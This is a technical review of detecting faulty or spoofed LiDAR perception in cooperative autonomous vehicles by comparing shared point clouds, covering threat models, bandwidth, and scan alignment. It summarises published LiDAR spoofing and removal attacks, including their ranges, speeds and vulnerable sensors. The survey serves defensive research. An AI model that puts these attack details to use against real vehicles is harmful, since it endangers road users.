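# Detecting faulty or spoofed perception in cooperative autonomous vehicles that share LiDAR point clouds

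## How LiDAR sees, and what vehicles gain by sharing it

In cooperative perception, vehicles and roadside units exchange sensor data, usually so that a vehicle can detect road users that its own sensors cannot. The shared data can also be used to check those sensors. If a vehicle's sensor is faulty or spoofed, a neighbour with a view of the same area may have data that contradict the error.

LiDAR (light detection and ranging) is the laser sensor from which many automated vehicles build a three-dimensional picture of the road. Attackers can spoof it by firing laser pulses that make it record false points or lose real ones. *Cooperative Perception for Safe Control of Autonomous Vehicles under LiDAR Spoofing Attacks* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents a system that checks a vehicle's scan against scans from nearby vehicles. A controller then keeps the vehicle away from areas that the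 comparison marks as unsafe.

### From laser pulses to boxes

The common type of LiDAR fires short laser pulses in known directions and times the echoes. The light travels to a surface and back, so the range is r = c·t/2, where c is the speed of light and t is the delay. An echo from a surface 20 metres away returns after about 133 nanoseconds, and a timing error of one nanosecond shifts the result by 15 centimetres. The direction comes from the sensor's own optics, which point a known way at the moment of firing. Zhang and colleagues accordingly describe each return by three numbers: the range r, a horizontal angle a and a vertical angle φ. Trigonometry converts these into coordinates around the sensor:

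x = r cos φ cos a,  y = r cos φ sin a,  z = r sin φ

The sensor's pose, meaning its position and orientation, then places the points in a frame that other vehicles can share.

All the points from one sweep make up a point cloud. A sensor with 64 beams, firing every 0.2 degrees as it turns, sends out 115,200 pulses per revolution. Some go into the sky and produce no echo, which leaves roughly 100,000 points. For real sensors, *ELiCv2* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports averages from about 35,000 to 121,000 points per sweep across four public datasets. Besides its three coordinates, each point usually includes the strength of its echo. No point has a label such as "car" or "person". Empty space has to be inferred from the points. For example, a return from 30 metres implies that the pulse met nothing solid on the way.

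A detector, normally a neural network, turns the points into boxes around obstacles. One widely used detector is PointPillars, which the cooperative system in *CoLC* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is built on. PointPillars divides the ground into square cells, 0.4 metres across in the *CoLC* experiments, and groups the points above each cell into a column. The network summarises each column as 64 numbers, and together these form a top-down image of the scene. It then searches the image for patterns it learned from labelled examples. For each object, it outputs a box (centre, length, width, height and heading), a class and a confidence score.

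The 2023 system also uses the boxes to sort the raw data. It first discards points that match walls on a stored map, then treats points below a height threshold as ground and groups the rest into obstacles by box. The detector may leave some points above the ground outside every box, but they remain in the cloud, so a later check can still use them.

### One street, two scans

In this example, the ego vehicle, which receives other vehicles' data and must decide how to drive, is travelling along a two-way street. A pedestrian 1.7 metres tall and half a metre wide stands in its lane, 20 metres ahead. A neighbouring vehicle approaches in the opposite lane, 20 metres beyond the pedestrian.

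With beams 0.2 degrees apart horizontally and 0.4 degrees apart vertically, about 85 of the ego vehicle's pulses strike the pedestrian, less than a thousandth of the sweep. If those points disappear, the cloud still shows the road, kerbs and parked cars correctly. Detectors look for clusters of points, not gaps, and gaps are common because dark, wet or distant surfaces often return too little light to register. False points are just as hard to notice. Eighty-five of them 12 metres ahead have valid ranges and angles, so the detector draws a box and the vehicle brakes for an obstacle that does not exist. The ego vehicle has no second record of the street to check either scan against, whether the cause is a defect, a spoofer or an object shaped to mislead the detector.

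The neighbour's pulses strike the far side of the pedestrian, so its cloud contains points where the ego vehicle's cloud has none. Its pulses pass through the supposed position of the false obstacle and return from the road behind, which they could not do if something solid stood there. The neighbour also covers the ground that the pedestrian hides from the ego vehicle, a strip that is half a metre wide at the pedestrian and widens to a metre over the next 20 metres.

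Most work on cooperative perception values that extra coverage. Huang, Liu and colleagues give an example in *Vehicle-to-Everything Cooperative Perception for Autonomous Driving*. A child runs into the street from behind a parked food truck that blocks a driverless hatchback's view, and a second car that sees the child warns the hatchback. Checking for faults, however, requires ground that both vehicles can see. When only a neighbour sees an area, its data can add information but cannot contradict another vehicle's. Zhang and colleagues therefore consult only neighbours whose scans overlap the ego vehicle's.

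A contradiction between scans does not by itself show which one is wrong. The 2023 design assumes that an attacker can spoof only one LiDAR at a time, so the false points will be missing from the neighbours' scans. This limit applied to the spoofing equipment demonstrated by then, but the assumption would fail if attackers had equipment that could target several LiDARs at once.

### Three things a neighbour can send

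Researchers classify cooperative perception by the stage at which vehicles combine their data. In Huang and colleagues' notation, an encoder turns raw data X into features F, and a decoder turns F into results Y. Features are the intermediate numbers inside a neural network, such as the top-down image described above. Early fusion combines X from several vehicles, intermediate fusion combines F, and late fusion combines Y. *LR-V2X* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) gives message sizes for each type of fusion on two real-world datasets, DAIR-V2X and V2X-Real. The last column below multiplies these sizes by ten sweeps a second to give a data rate.

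| Fusion | What the neighbour sends | What the receiver computes | Size per sweep | Data rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Raw points | decode(encode(fuse(X₁ … Xₙ))) | 1.0–2.4 MB | 80–192 Mbit/s |
| Intermediate, dense | Full feature map | decode(fuse(F₁ … Fₙ)) | 8 MB | 640 Mbit/s |
| Intermediate, compact | Compressed features | decode(fuse(F₁ … Fₙ)) | 128 KB | 10 Mbit/s |
| Late | Up to 150 boxes | fuse(Y₁ … Yₙ) | at most 5.4 KB | 0.4 Mbit/s |

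Uncompressed features take more room than the points they came from, so intermediate fusion saves bandwidth only after heavy compression.

Accuracy comparisons do not clearly favour one way of sharing LiDAR data. The usual measure, average precision, rewards a detector for finding objects and penalises false reports. A detection counts only if its box overlaps the true box by a set amount. On the simulated dataset V2XSet, at 70% overlap, Han and colleagues measured 57 for a vehicle on its own, 76 with late fusion, which shares detected boxes, and 88 with early fusion, which shares raw point clouds. On DAIR-V2X the figures were 53, 43 and 64, so late fusion did worse than a vehicle on its own. *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 400 publications, treats early fusion as close to an upper bound when bandwidth is ample and alignment is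 good. However, the compact-feature method of Yang and colleagues beat their early-fusion baseline on DAIR-V2X by 76 to 69, at 50% overlap.

For detecting faults, the stronger argument for sharing raw points is that the receiver can repeat the neighbour's analysis. If the neighbour's detector misses a pedestrian, late fusion gives the ego vehicle a list of boxes with no pedestrian in it. The ego vehicle cannot tell from the list alone whether the road is empty or the detector missed someone.

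Features retain more information, but only a matching network can interpret them. *SimBEV2X* (2026) notes that intermediate fusion, which combines features from several vehicles, assumes that all vehicles use identical feature extractors and loses much of its performance when they don't. Han and colleagues found that when vehicles use different detectors, intermediate fusion can perform worse than no sharing.

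Sharing raw points avoids both problems. In Zhang and colleagues' system, the ego vehicle collects the neighbour's scan, its position, and its sensor's noise and resolution limits. It converts the points to its own frame, then removes the ground, groups points by box, and works out which ground each obstacle hides, just as it does with its own scan. It also keeps the points that fall outside every box. The pedestrian's returns are in the data even if the neighbour's detector missed the pedestrian. Repeating the analysis exposes errors in the neighbour's processing, but it doesn't protect against a neighbour that sends fabricated points.

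### The price in bandwidth

A sweep of 100,000 points takes up 1.6 megabytes if each point is stored as four 4-byte numbers. At ten sweeps a second, one neighbouring vehicle sends 128 Mbit/s before compression.

Vehicle radios carry far less. *Fresh, Not Full* (2026) uses measurements from CooperScene, a benchmark recorded with commercial C-V2X radios (cellular vehicle-to-everything, a family of standards for vehicle communication). With the detector that sent the least data of the six, compressed features from three neighbours totalled 178.5 kilobytes and took 893 milliseconds to arrive, a rate of 1.6 Mbit/s. A single raw sweep would take eight seconds at that rate. V2X-ViT, a detector that sends more feature data, waited almost ten seconds for it, and its average precision fell from 0.74 with an unlimited link to 0.52.

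The available spectrum limits what better radios could achieve. The FCC, the United States communications regulator, reserves 30 MHz for vehicle communication, and Venable's *FCC Adopts Final Rules on C-V2X in 5.9 GHz for Auto Safety* (2024) explains that the rules split it into three 10 MHz channels. One uncompressed 128 Mbit/s stream would need the whole band at more than 4 bits per second per hertz, leaving no capacity for other vehicles in range.

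Commercial mobile networks offer more bandwidth. In a test bed in Dresden, *VALISENS* (2025) measured 5G uplink speeds of 65 to 80 Mbit/s, about half of what one raw LiDAR stream requires.

Compression closes much of the gap. Kim and colleagues encode only the positions of points, rounded to a grid. Their basic encoder needs about 11 to 16 bits per point with 4-millimetre cells and about 2.5 to 6 bits with 64-millimetre cells, depending on the dataset. Sending 100,000 points ten times a second would therefore take about 11 to 16 Mbit/s on the fine grid and 2.5 to 6 Mbit/s on the coarse one. Even the coarse version exceeds the measured C-V2X rate, but a 5G uplink could carry it easily. *ELiC* (2025), a paper on an earlier version of the same codec, cites evidence that the coarse setting keeps most points and is sufficient for practical use.

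The coarse grid is also faster to process. On an embedded NVIDIA computer, encoding and decoding one sweep of the densest dataset took a total of 209 milliseconds with a 4-millimetre grid and 56 milliseconds with a 64-millimetre grid, compared with the 100 milliseconds between sweeps. The tests measured bit rates, speed and geometric error, but not whether a fault check works as well on the rounded points.

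The other remedy is to send fewer points. Han and colleagues tried sending only the points on objects and lost considerable accuracy; sending only the background worked better. In their final method, the neighbour scores each point and sends a fifth of those on objects and a random share of the rest. The receiver then fills the gaps with a learned model. With half the data, this method roughly matched full early fusion. It has two weaknesses for fault checking. The neighbour's software decides which points count as objects, so its errors affect what the ego vehicle receives. The points the model fills in are predictions, so they cannot count as a second observation.

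A vehicle could instead request the points from one region. Hu and colleagues describe systems that request data from neighbours only for areas where their own confidence is low. If the region held 5% of the sweep and compressed as well as the whole, sending it would take 0.1 to 0.3 Mbit/s on the coarse grid, which fits even the slow link. But low confidence is a poor trigger here, because when the pedestrian is missing from the ego vehicle's scan, the road looks empty and nothing prompts a request. The vehicle would have to request a fixed region, such as the lane ahead up to the stopping distance, regardless of its own detector's output.

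### What vehicles share today

Existing standards mostly avoid the problem by sending detections instead of point clouds. The survey by Hu and colleagues describes the Collective Perception Service of ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, whose messages list perceived objects along with information about the sensors and the regions they cover. The coverage information helps the receiver distinguish areas the sender did not observe from areas where it found nothing, but it cannot reveal objects the sender's detector missed. In North America, the SAE standard J3224 defines a comparable sensor-sharing message built around detected objects.

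Such messages are small. *VALISENS* reports 33 kilobytes a second for 81 objects updated ten times a second, or about 40 bytes per object per update. But researchers are still studying whether direct radio links can carry them in heavy traffic, and *The Role of Collective Perception and 5G NR-V2X Sidelink in Road Safety* (2026) simulates this for a congested highway. Raw point clouds fit the current system even less well. *Network Optimization Aspects of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) observes that the strict V2X message formats do not suit them and proposes sending them over 5G.

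Point-cloud sharing exists as a prototype. In *A Software-Defined Radio Testbed for Distributed LiDAR Point Cloud Sharing*, Hernandez, Bryce and colleagues (2025) sent point clouds between nodes over IEEE 802.11p, a relative of Wi-Fi, and merged them at the receiving end. The United States is replacing 802.11p with C-V2X in a two-year transition that the FCC started on 13 December 2024.

Bandwidth has also shaped security research. *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) excludes early fusion because transmitting raw point clouds takes too much bandwidth and few existing defences support it. Its results therefore concern vehicles that exchange features, boxes or occupancy maps, and apply to raw point clouds only where the same reasoning holds.

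A vehicle that receives its neighbours' points and wants to check its own scan against them has to go through the following steps:

1. Choose the faults and attacks to plan for.
2. Align the scans and mark the ground that each leaves in doubt.
3. Compare the views and name the fault.
4. Allow for neighbours that are mistaken or dishonest.
5. Turn the remaining disagreement into an unsafe region.
6. Keep the vehicle out of that region.
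7. Test the whole system.

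## Choosing the faults and attacks to plan for

Comparing scans can reveal only errors that make the scans differ, so a designer first has to list the possible errors and work out how each one changes the points. The errors fall into four classes.

Sensor faults arise without an attacker, for example when dirt covers part of the sensor's window, a sector of the sweep stops producing data, or a knock turns the sensor on its mount. A working sensor also gives a misleading scan if the vehicle's pose estimate is wrong. In LiDAR spoofing, an attacker either makes an obstacle appear where there is none (a phantom obstacle) or hides a real one (a removal attack). An adversarial object is a real object whose shape prevents the detector from recognising it, although the laser still hits it. In data fabrication, a participant in the sharing network sends false data, regardless of what its own sensor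 recorded.

| Error | Victim's scan | Neighbour's scan | Effect on points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor fault: dirt or lost sector | A gap at a fixed angle to the sensor | Normal returns from the same ground | Takes away |
| Sensor fault: misalignment or wrong pose | Every object present but displaced | The same objects in their true places | Moves |
| Spoofing: phantom obstacle | A solid-looking cluster, with no returns from behind it | Open road at that position | Adds, and replaces true returns |
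| Spoofing: removal by scattering | Random points along the affected beams | The obstacle | Takes away and adds |
| Spoofing: removal by discarding | A gap where the obstacle and nearby road should be | The obstacle | Takes away |
| Adversarial object | The object's points, but no box around them | The object's points from another side, perhaps also without a box | Neither |
| Data fabrication | Correct | An extra obstacle or a missing one in the false message; other neighbours' scans are correct | Adds or takes away, in the message only |

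Some rows produce the same disagreement: a phantom in one scan looks like a deletion from the other.

### Faults without an attacker

A misaligned sensor produces errors that grow with distance. Turning the sensor by a small angle θ, in radians, shifts a point at range r sideways by about rθ. A one-degree error shifts a point by 35 centimetres at 20 metres and by 87 centimetres at 50 metres. Beyond about 29 metres, the shift exceeds the half-metre width of the pedestrian in the earlier example, so two scans of one person appear to show two people side by side. An error in the vehicle's position moves every point by the same amount.

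Dirt on the sensor and lost scan sectors leave a gap in the point cloud that turns with the vehicle. A gap caused by a roadside spoofer depends on where the device is and which object it is hiding, so it should be possible to tell the two kinds of gap apart after a few seconds of driving.

The 2023 system performs "fault detection, identification and isolation", but its threat model covers only attacks. It has no category for a sensor knocked out of alignment, so if such a sensor reported a real car in the wrong place, the system would probably classify the car as a phantom. In 2026, Capraru, Lupu and colleagues reported in *IEEE Vehicular Technology Magazine* that they had found no systematic study of how rain affects spoofing and hiding attacks.

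A recent attack imitates a sensor fault. *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* (Laskov, 2026) describes the "Perspective-Shift Attack", which a group from Munich presented in August 2026. The attacker sticks a particular tape over a LiDAR or camera, so the attack needs physical contact with the car but no laser. If the tape changes the apparent direction of objects, as the name suggests, the effect would resemble a misaligned sensor, with points appearing in different places from where a neighbouring car's clean sensor records them. Opaque tape would look like dirt. Comparing scans works the same way whether the tape was applied deliberately or not.

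### The 2023 threat model

Zhang and colleagues write a spoofed scan as S ∪ e′, where S is the original set of points and e′ the set of false ones. They consider three attacks:

- In the phantom attack, which they call a non-existing obstacle (NEO), the false points make the detector report an obstacle between the spoofer and the sensor.
- In the physical removal attack (PRA), false points appear between the sensor and a real obstacle. The receiver discards the obstacle's own returns, and the detector reports nothing there.
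- The adversarial object (AO) is undetectable to the detector over some range of distances and angles.

At most one of these attacks occurs at a time, and the vehicle does not know in advance which one. A spoofer can compromise only one LiDAR, but an adversarial object may mislead several. The model excludes attacks on the vehicle's positioning. It also excludes dishonest participants, so every neighbour sends what its sensor recorded.

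Removal has three variants. In PRA1, the uncompromised LiDAR can observe all of the area containing the false points. It can observe part of that area in PRA2 and none of it in PRA3.

In the earlier street example, geometry determines the variant. The pedestrian stands 20 metres ahead of the ego vehicle, and the neighbour is 20 metres beyond the pedestrian, in the opposite lane. Suppose the lanes are 3.5 metres apart and the false points form a cluster 12 metres ahead of the ego vehicle. The cluster must be at least 0.3 metres wide to cover the pedestrian as seen from the ego vehicle. The pedestrian blocks the neighbour's view of a strip that, where the cluster is, measures 0.7 metres wide and is centred 1.4 metres to one side of the cluster. A narrow cluster lies outside this blind strip, in clear view of the neighbour, which makes this PRA1. A cluster 2.6 metres wide would reach into the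 strip, giving PRA2. If the neighbour were directly in line with the ego vehicle and the pedestrian, the strip would be centred on the cluster, and any cluster between 0.3 and 0.7 metres wide could lie entirely inside it, which is PRA3. In all three cases the neighbour still records the pedestrian.

### What a removal attack leaves behind

The 2023 design relies on false points being present. For removal attacks, Zhang and colleagues cite the one that *You Can't See Me* (Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated, but that attack leaves no false points in the data the vehicle uses.

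This attack hides obstacles by exploiting two ordinary features of LiDAR processing. By default, most spinning sensors keep only the strongest echo from each pulse. The sensor and the driving software also discard points very close to the sensor, where measurements are unreliable. The attack produces strong false echoes inside that zone. The sensor keeps them instead of the true echoes, and the filter then deletes them, so neither the obstacle nor the false points appear in the point cloud. Setting the sensor to record two echoes per pulse did not help, because the false echoes were strong enough to be the only ones it captured.

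Whether a fault check can find false points near the sensor therefore depends on where it reads the data. Cao and colleagues found that the Velodyne VLP-16, a common research sensor with 16 beams, internally discards points within 40 centimetres. Apollo, Baidu's driving software, discards those within 90 centimetres. A check that read the sensor's output before Apollo filtered it could find false points between the two limits. No software check could find points within the sensor's own limit, because the sensor never outputs them.

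The resulting gap still differs from an empty road, whose surface would return echoes. In the gap, the sensor records no echoes from the pulses that should have hit the pedestrian or the nearby ground. Cao and colleagues tested a check based on azimuth, the horizontal angle of each return. It flagged all the attack traces in their test and passed 99.98% of the normal ones.

A newer kind of removal attack does leave false points. *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023) introduced high-frequency removal, which overwhelms true echoes with false ones that arrive at random times, so each affected point moves to a random range along its own beam. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) describes the result as close to random noise, with no structure that could be used to recover the original scene.

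In Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues' mathematical model, the random ranges extend to about 150 metres, so a sensor with a 100-metre limit would discard about a third of them and report the rest. About 11 of the 85 pulses aimed at the pedestrian in the example would produce false points in the 20 metres between the vehicle and the pedestrian. Other false points would surround them, because the attack affected a sector at least 70 degrees wide on most of the sensors tested. The trace in the 2023 simulation was much more compact, with Gaussian noise confined to a cylinder 8 metres ahead of the vehicle.

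The 2023 check handles scattered points better than a clean gap because it starts from the boxes and leftover points in the ego vehicle's own scan. If no points are left over, it rules out any further attack or obstacle, even when the neighbour's scan contains a pedestrian. A design that covers point removal therefore has to treat missing returns as evidence too.

### Which sensors are vulnerable

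Almost all early spoofing research used the VLP-16. Attackers could inject about 10 false points into its scans in 2017, and more than 6,000 in later measurements by Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, who studied nine LiDARs. Six of the nine were newer designs. Five of those vary the timing of their pulses at random, and the sixth marks its pulses so that it can recognise its own echoes, which is called pulse fingerprinting. Manufacturers added both features to stop LiDARs interfering with one another. The table shows how many points were affected on the seven sensors with full results.

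| Sensor | Protective feature | False points added | True points removed by discarding | True points removed by scattering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velodyne VLP-16 | None | 6,523 | 6,621 | 5,358 |
| Velodyne VLP-32c | None | 9,711 | 9,711 | 8,778 |
| Ouster OS1-32 | Random timing | 28 | Not applicable | 28 |
| Robosense Helios | Random timing | 3,203 | Not applicable | 4,108 |
| Livox Horizon | Random timing | 19,182 | Not applicable | 19,200 |
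| Intel L515 | Random timing | 321 | Not applicable | 206,000 |
| Hesai XT32 | Fingerprinting | 113 | Not applicable | 113 |

The discarding attack works only if the attacker can predict when the sensor will fire, so random timing and fingerprinting both block it. The scattering attack doesn't require this prediction, and it still worked on most of the newer sensors. The low figure for the OS1-32 is weak evidence about its design, because the sensor uses an unusual wavelength and the researchers had no matching laser.

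The same attack can leave very different traces depending on the sensor. On the Horizon, the attack removed and added almost equal numbers of points. On the L515, one attack removed 206,000 points and a similar one added only 321, probably because that sensor's range is 9 metres and most false echoes appear to come from farther away. A check for leftover false points would find many on the Horizon but almost none on the L515.

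Newer sensors offer more protection against phantoms. The researchers could place points in any chosen shape only on the VLP-16, with errors of about 10 centimetres within a sweep and 35 centimetres between sweeps. They then fed simulated phantom cars to five detectors trained on KITTI, a public driving dataset. Without random timing, the detectors accepted 80% to 100% of the phantoms. With the timing variation measured on real sensors, the average acceptance rates fell to between 16% and 34%. The training data mattered as much as the sensor. One detector trained on a different dataset, nuScenes, accepted every phantom even with random timing.

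Fingerprinting cut the success of earlier removal attacks by 63% on average. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) reports an attack that defeats it. Within a window 20 degrees wide and 16 degrees high, the attack removed 96% of the points on the XT32 and all of them on the Hesai AT128, both of which use fingerprinting.

### Range and speed

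Until 2025, no attack had been shown to work from more than 15 metres away. The fastest approaching vehicle attacked in those earlier tests was moving at 5 km/h, and Cao and colleagues removed 90% of an obstacle's points with 92.7% success at that speed. Their equipment worked from up to 10 metres away and could reliably blank out a sector of about 45 degrees.

Sato, Suzuki and colleagues extended this to 110 metres and 60 km/h on a private test road. Their device stood at the roadside, 10 metres from a pedestrian, while a car with a LiDAR on its roof drove towards them. The table shows how often the detector missed the pedestrian during the attack at 60 km/h and how often it did so with no attack.

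| Distance to pedestrian | Horizon, attacked | Horizon, no attack | AT128, attacked | AT128, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 100% | 24% | 100% | 0% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 6% | 100% | 0% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 11% | 100% | 30% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 0% | 87% | 47% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 0% | 50% | 51% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 0% | 72% | 50% |
| 0–10 m | 85% | 50% | 27% | 68% |

The Horizon results are strong evidence that the attack can hide a pedestrian, because the detector worked well without the attack and almost never found the pedestrian during it, down to 20 metres. The researchers give 20 metres as the braking distance at 60 km/h, excluding reaction time. The AT128 results show that the attack clearly worked only beyond 30 metres. From 20 to 30 metres, the detector missed the pedestrian about half the time with or without the attack. Driving faster did not protect the vehicle with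 either sensor.

A car travelling at 60 km/h takes three seconds, or 30 sweeps of a 10 Hz LiDAR, to go from 70 to 20 metres away from a stationary object. A neighbouring vehicle's data has to arrive and the check has to finish within that time.

At 60 km/h, the device also created a false wall of about 1,000 points at 20 to 30 metres against the older VLP-32c. In separate low-speed trials, the researchers attacked a vehicle controlled by Autoware, an open-source driving system. The vehicle stopped for a false wall at 15 km/h and, at 5 km/h, hit an inflatable car that the attack had hidden. No one has shown these outcomes with a self-driving system in control at 60 km/h. *From Lab to Road*, the team's journal article (Suzuki, Sato and colleagues, 2025), covers detecting such attacks as well as carrying them out.

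None of these experiments used a drone. The 110-metre device stood on a flat road at the same height as the victim's sensor and turned only from side to side, so its results do not show that an airborne attack would work.

### Can an attacker spoof two LiDARs?

Zhang and colleagues considered only attacks that spoof one LiDAR, because the spoofing hardware could inject points only within a very narrow angle and convincingly deceiving several vehicles would require burdensome coordination between several devices.

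The first reason is out of date, since spoofers can now affect more than 80 degrees of a sensor's view. But to attack two vehicles, one device would still have to hit both sensors with its beam. The 2025 system tracks a single LiDAR with two beams, each 60 centimetres across, and cars on the road are farther apart than that. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues considered it "not technically difficult" to attack several LiDARs by running several systems at once, but they did not test this.

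Phantoms are still hard to coordinate across two vehicles. Two devices would have to place matching surfaces at one position in two scans taken from different angles, and newer sensors make it hard to place even one surface accurately. Removal by scattering is much easier because each device only has to destroy the returns from the same pedestrian, and the false points in the two scans don't need to match. The one-LiDAR assumption is therefore reasonable for phantoms but weak for removal. If both vehicles lose the pedestrian, neither scan contains the obstacle that would expose the attack. A cautious design would treat a gap or a patch of noise as unobserved ground, even when two vehicles report it.

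### Spoofing that moves the whole scan

The 2023 model excludes attacks on positioning, but a LiDAR spoofer can cause positioning errors too. Many vehicles estimate their movement by matching each scan to earlier ones, a method called SLAM (simultaneous localisation and mapping). In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) showed that false points from a single roadside device can mislead this matching. Earlier attacks worked mainly in places with few distinctive features, but this one also worked in urban and indoor settings, in simulations and real-world experiments covering four SLAM systems. They cite an estimate that a position error of 0.29 metres on ordinary roads, or 0.74 metres on motorways, may be enough for a vehicle to leave its lane.

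An error of 0.29 metres is large when comparing scans, since it is more than half the width of the pedestrian. It also affects every object at once, because the ego vehicle uses its own pose to place the neighbour's points. A vehicle can check for such errors without a neighbour by comparing its SLAM position with its inertial sensors, which spoofing does not affect. Nagata and colleagues report more than 90% accuracy for such a detector.

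*SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks on autonomous vehicles, lists delayed detection as another effect of spoofing. If an ego vehicle travelling at 60 km/h compared results that were one sweep (0.1 seconds) old with a neighbour's current scan, stationary objects could appear displaced by 1.7 metres. A threat model that covers spoofing therefore needs to include pose and timing errors as well as false and missing obstacles.

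### Objects that mislead several vehicles

*Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021), a survey, describes an experiment in which a specially shaped object on a car's roof hid the whole car from LiDAR detection 80% of the time. The car and the object still reflected the laser, but the detector failed to recognise the car, so another vehicle with the same detector might also miss it. A neighbour's different viewpoint may help, since such objects work only over certain distances and angles. Points above the ground that lie outside every detected bounding box are more dependable evidence of a missed car, and both vehicles' scans should include them.

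Mirrors are harder to classify. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) examines attacks that use ordinary flat mirrors and no laser. A pulse that hits a mirror travels on to another object and returns by the same route. The sensor calculates the object's position as if the pulse had travelled in a straight line, which places the object behind the mirror. A car 5 metres in front of the mirror appears 5 metres behind it.

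The position of this false image does not depend on where the viewer is, so two vehicles that receive echoes from the same car through the mirror will record it at the same false position, and each scan will seem to confirm the other. Another vehicle can expose the phantom only if it can see the ground behind the mirror, where it would record open ground. The 2023 model does not include this case, in which a phantom appears in several scans without any spoofer.

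### False data from a participant

An attacker can fabricate shared data without using a laser or altering the ego vehicle's own scan. *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2023) assumes an attacker who controls at least one participating vehicle and can alter its data before sending. Encryption and message authentication do not prevent this, because the attacker changes the data before those protections are applied.

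The attacker aims to add or remove an object at a chosen place in the victim's combined view. When vehicles share raw points, the false cloud has to look physically possible, with realistic laser angles and point density and no returns from ground that the added object would hide. A vehicle therefore cannot rely on finding obvious defects in the message. In simulated traffic, the attacks succeeded more than 86% of the time, whether vehicles shared raw points or neural-network features. In tests with three real vehicles running Apollo, the attacks caused hard braking and collisions.

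The study by Zhang, Jin and colleagues assumes some honest vehicles are present and leaves out physical spoofing. The 2023 system covers spoofing but assumes neighbours are honest. Neither covers an attacker who has both a roadside spoofer and a car in the network. Such an attacker could remove a pedestrian from both the ego vehicle's scan and the neighbour's message. Both would then show a clear road, and only a third, honest observer with a view of the same ground could show otherwise.

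## Aligning the scans and marking the ground in doubt

The ego vehicle receives a neighbour's points in the neighbour's coordinates and a moment after they were recorded, so it must convert them to its own coordinates and correct for the delay before comparing the scans. Even perfectly aligned points will not coincide, because the two vehicles usually see different sides of an object. The ego vehicle therefore compares areas of ground, both those that an obstacle covers or hides and those that a scan shows to be clear.

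### Placing a neighbour's points

Seen from above, a pose consists of a position t and a heading θ. If p is a point in the neighbour's frame, its position q in the ego vehicle's frame is

q = R(−θ_E) · [ R(θ_N) · p + t_N − t_E ]

where R(θ) turns a vector through the angle θ, and N and E stand for the neighbour and the ego vehicle. The formula turns the point by the neighbour's heading and adds the neighbour's position, which gives map coordinates. It then subtracts the ego vehicle's position and undoes the ego vehicle's heading.

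In the earlier street example, the ego vehicle is at (0, 0) with heading 0°, and the neighbour is at (40, 3.5) with heading 180°. The neighbour records the pedestrian 20 metres ahead and 3.5 metres to its left, at (20, 3.5) in its own coordinates. Rotating this by 180° gives (−20, −3.5), and adding the neighbour's position gives (20, 0), which is 20 metres in front of the ego vehicle.

Existing messages carry most of the data needed to align scans. According to *The Role of Collective Perception and 5G NR-V2X Sidelink in Road Safety*, the European collective perception message includes the sender's reference time and position, and a vehicle also reports its heading. Aligning raw points also requires the sensor's pitch and roll. A pitch error of 0.2 degrees raises or lowers a point 50 metres away by 17 centimetres, enough to make a stretch of road look like a low obstacle.

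A heading error of 0.2 degrees shifts a point 50 metres away sideways by about 17 centimetres. *Towards Collaborative Joint Perception and Prediction* (2026) puts the typical error of satellite positioning at 1 to 3 metres, or two to six times the width of a pedestrian. Better equipment reduces this error, and Zhang, Jin and colleagues assume errors below 0.1 metres, citing a maker of inertial navigation units.

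Recorded data suggest that such accuracy is hard to achieve between separate platforms. *CoMET* (Sun, Huang and Cao, 2026) examined V2X-Seq, a dataset recorded by vehicles and roadside LiDARs on real roads. People had labelled the same objects separately in both views, so the labels should coincide after alignment. In 19.6% of frames with at least three shared objects, the typical displacement exceeded 1.5 metres.

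Delay adds another error, because an object moving at 15 m/s travels 1.5 metres from its recorded position in 100 milliseconds. Stationary objects stay in the right place if the ego vehicle uses the neighbour's pose from the moment of the scan. If the timestamps are wrong, it pairs the points with the wrong pose, and stationary objects appear in the wrong place too. When Sun and colleagues simulated a 100-millisecond timing error in the ego vehicle's pose, average precision at 70% overlap fell from 85 to 71.

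### Correcting the pose

One way to improve a pose is to shift one scan over another until they fit. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Barrier Certificate based Safe Control for LiDAR-based Systems under Sensor Faults*, an earlier paper by some of the 2023 team, use a common method called the normal distributions transform. It divides the space into cells and summarises the first scan's points in each cell by their mean q and their spread Σ. For a trial shift r, each point p of the second scan then receives the score

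exp( −½ (p − r − q)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (p − r − q) )

The score is 1 for a perfect fit and close to 0 for a point far from the cell's mean. The algorithm adjusts r to maximize the total score.

Because this method uses raw points, it can align scans on walls, poles and kerbs even when the vehicles have no detected object in common. The 2023 system deletes mapped structures early in its processing, so a vehicle using both methods would have to align the scans before that step. *V2VLoc* (2025) describes a neural network that finds a vehicle's pose from its LiDAR scan without satellite positioning. The network also predicts the size of its error, which a fault check could use to set how much disagreement to tolerate.

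Systems that share only bounding boxes can align them using objects that both sides detect, which Sun and colleagues call anchors. In their model, an object's received position equals its true position minus a shift δ, which is the same for every object in the message, plus an error specific to that object. The gap between the two boxes around an anchor is therefore a measurement of δ. The ego vehicle can then correct the position of every object in the message, including those it cannot see itself.

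In V2X-Seq, a message had about three anchors on average, but 38% of messages had none. The method therefore tracks the shift over time with a Kalman filter, which updates a running estimate from each new measurement z:

new estimate = old estimate + k · (z − old estimate)

The weight k rises with the number of anchors and with the time since the last one. With no anchors, k is zero, so the estimate stays the same while its uncertainty grows. With the settings used for the main results and a typical number of anchors, k is about 0.17, so the estimate averages the measurements over roughly a second.

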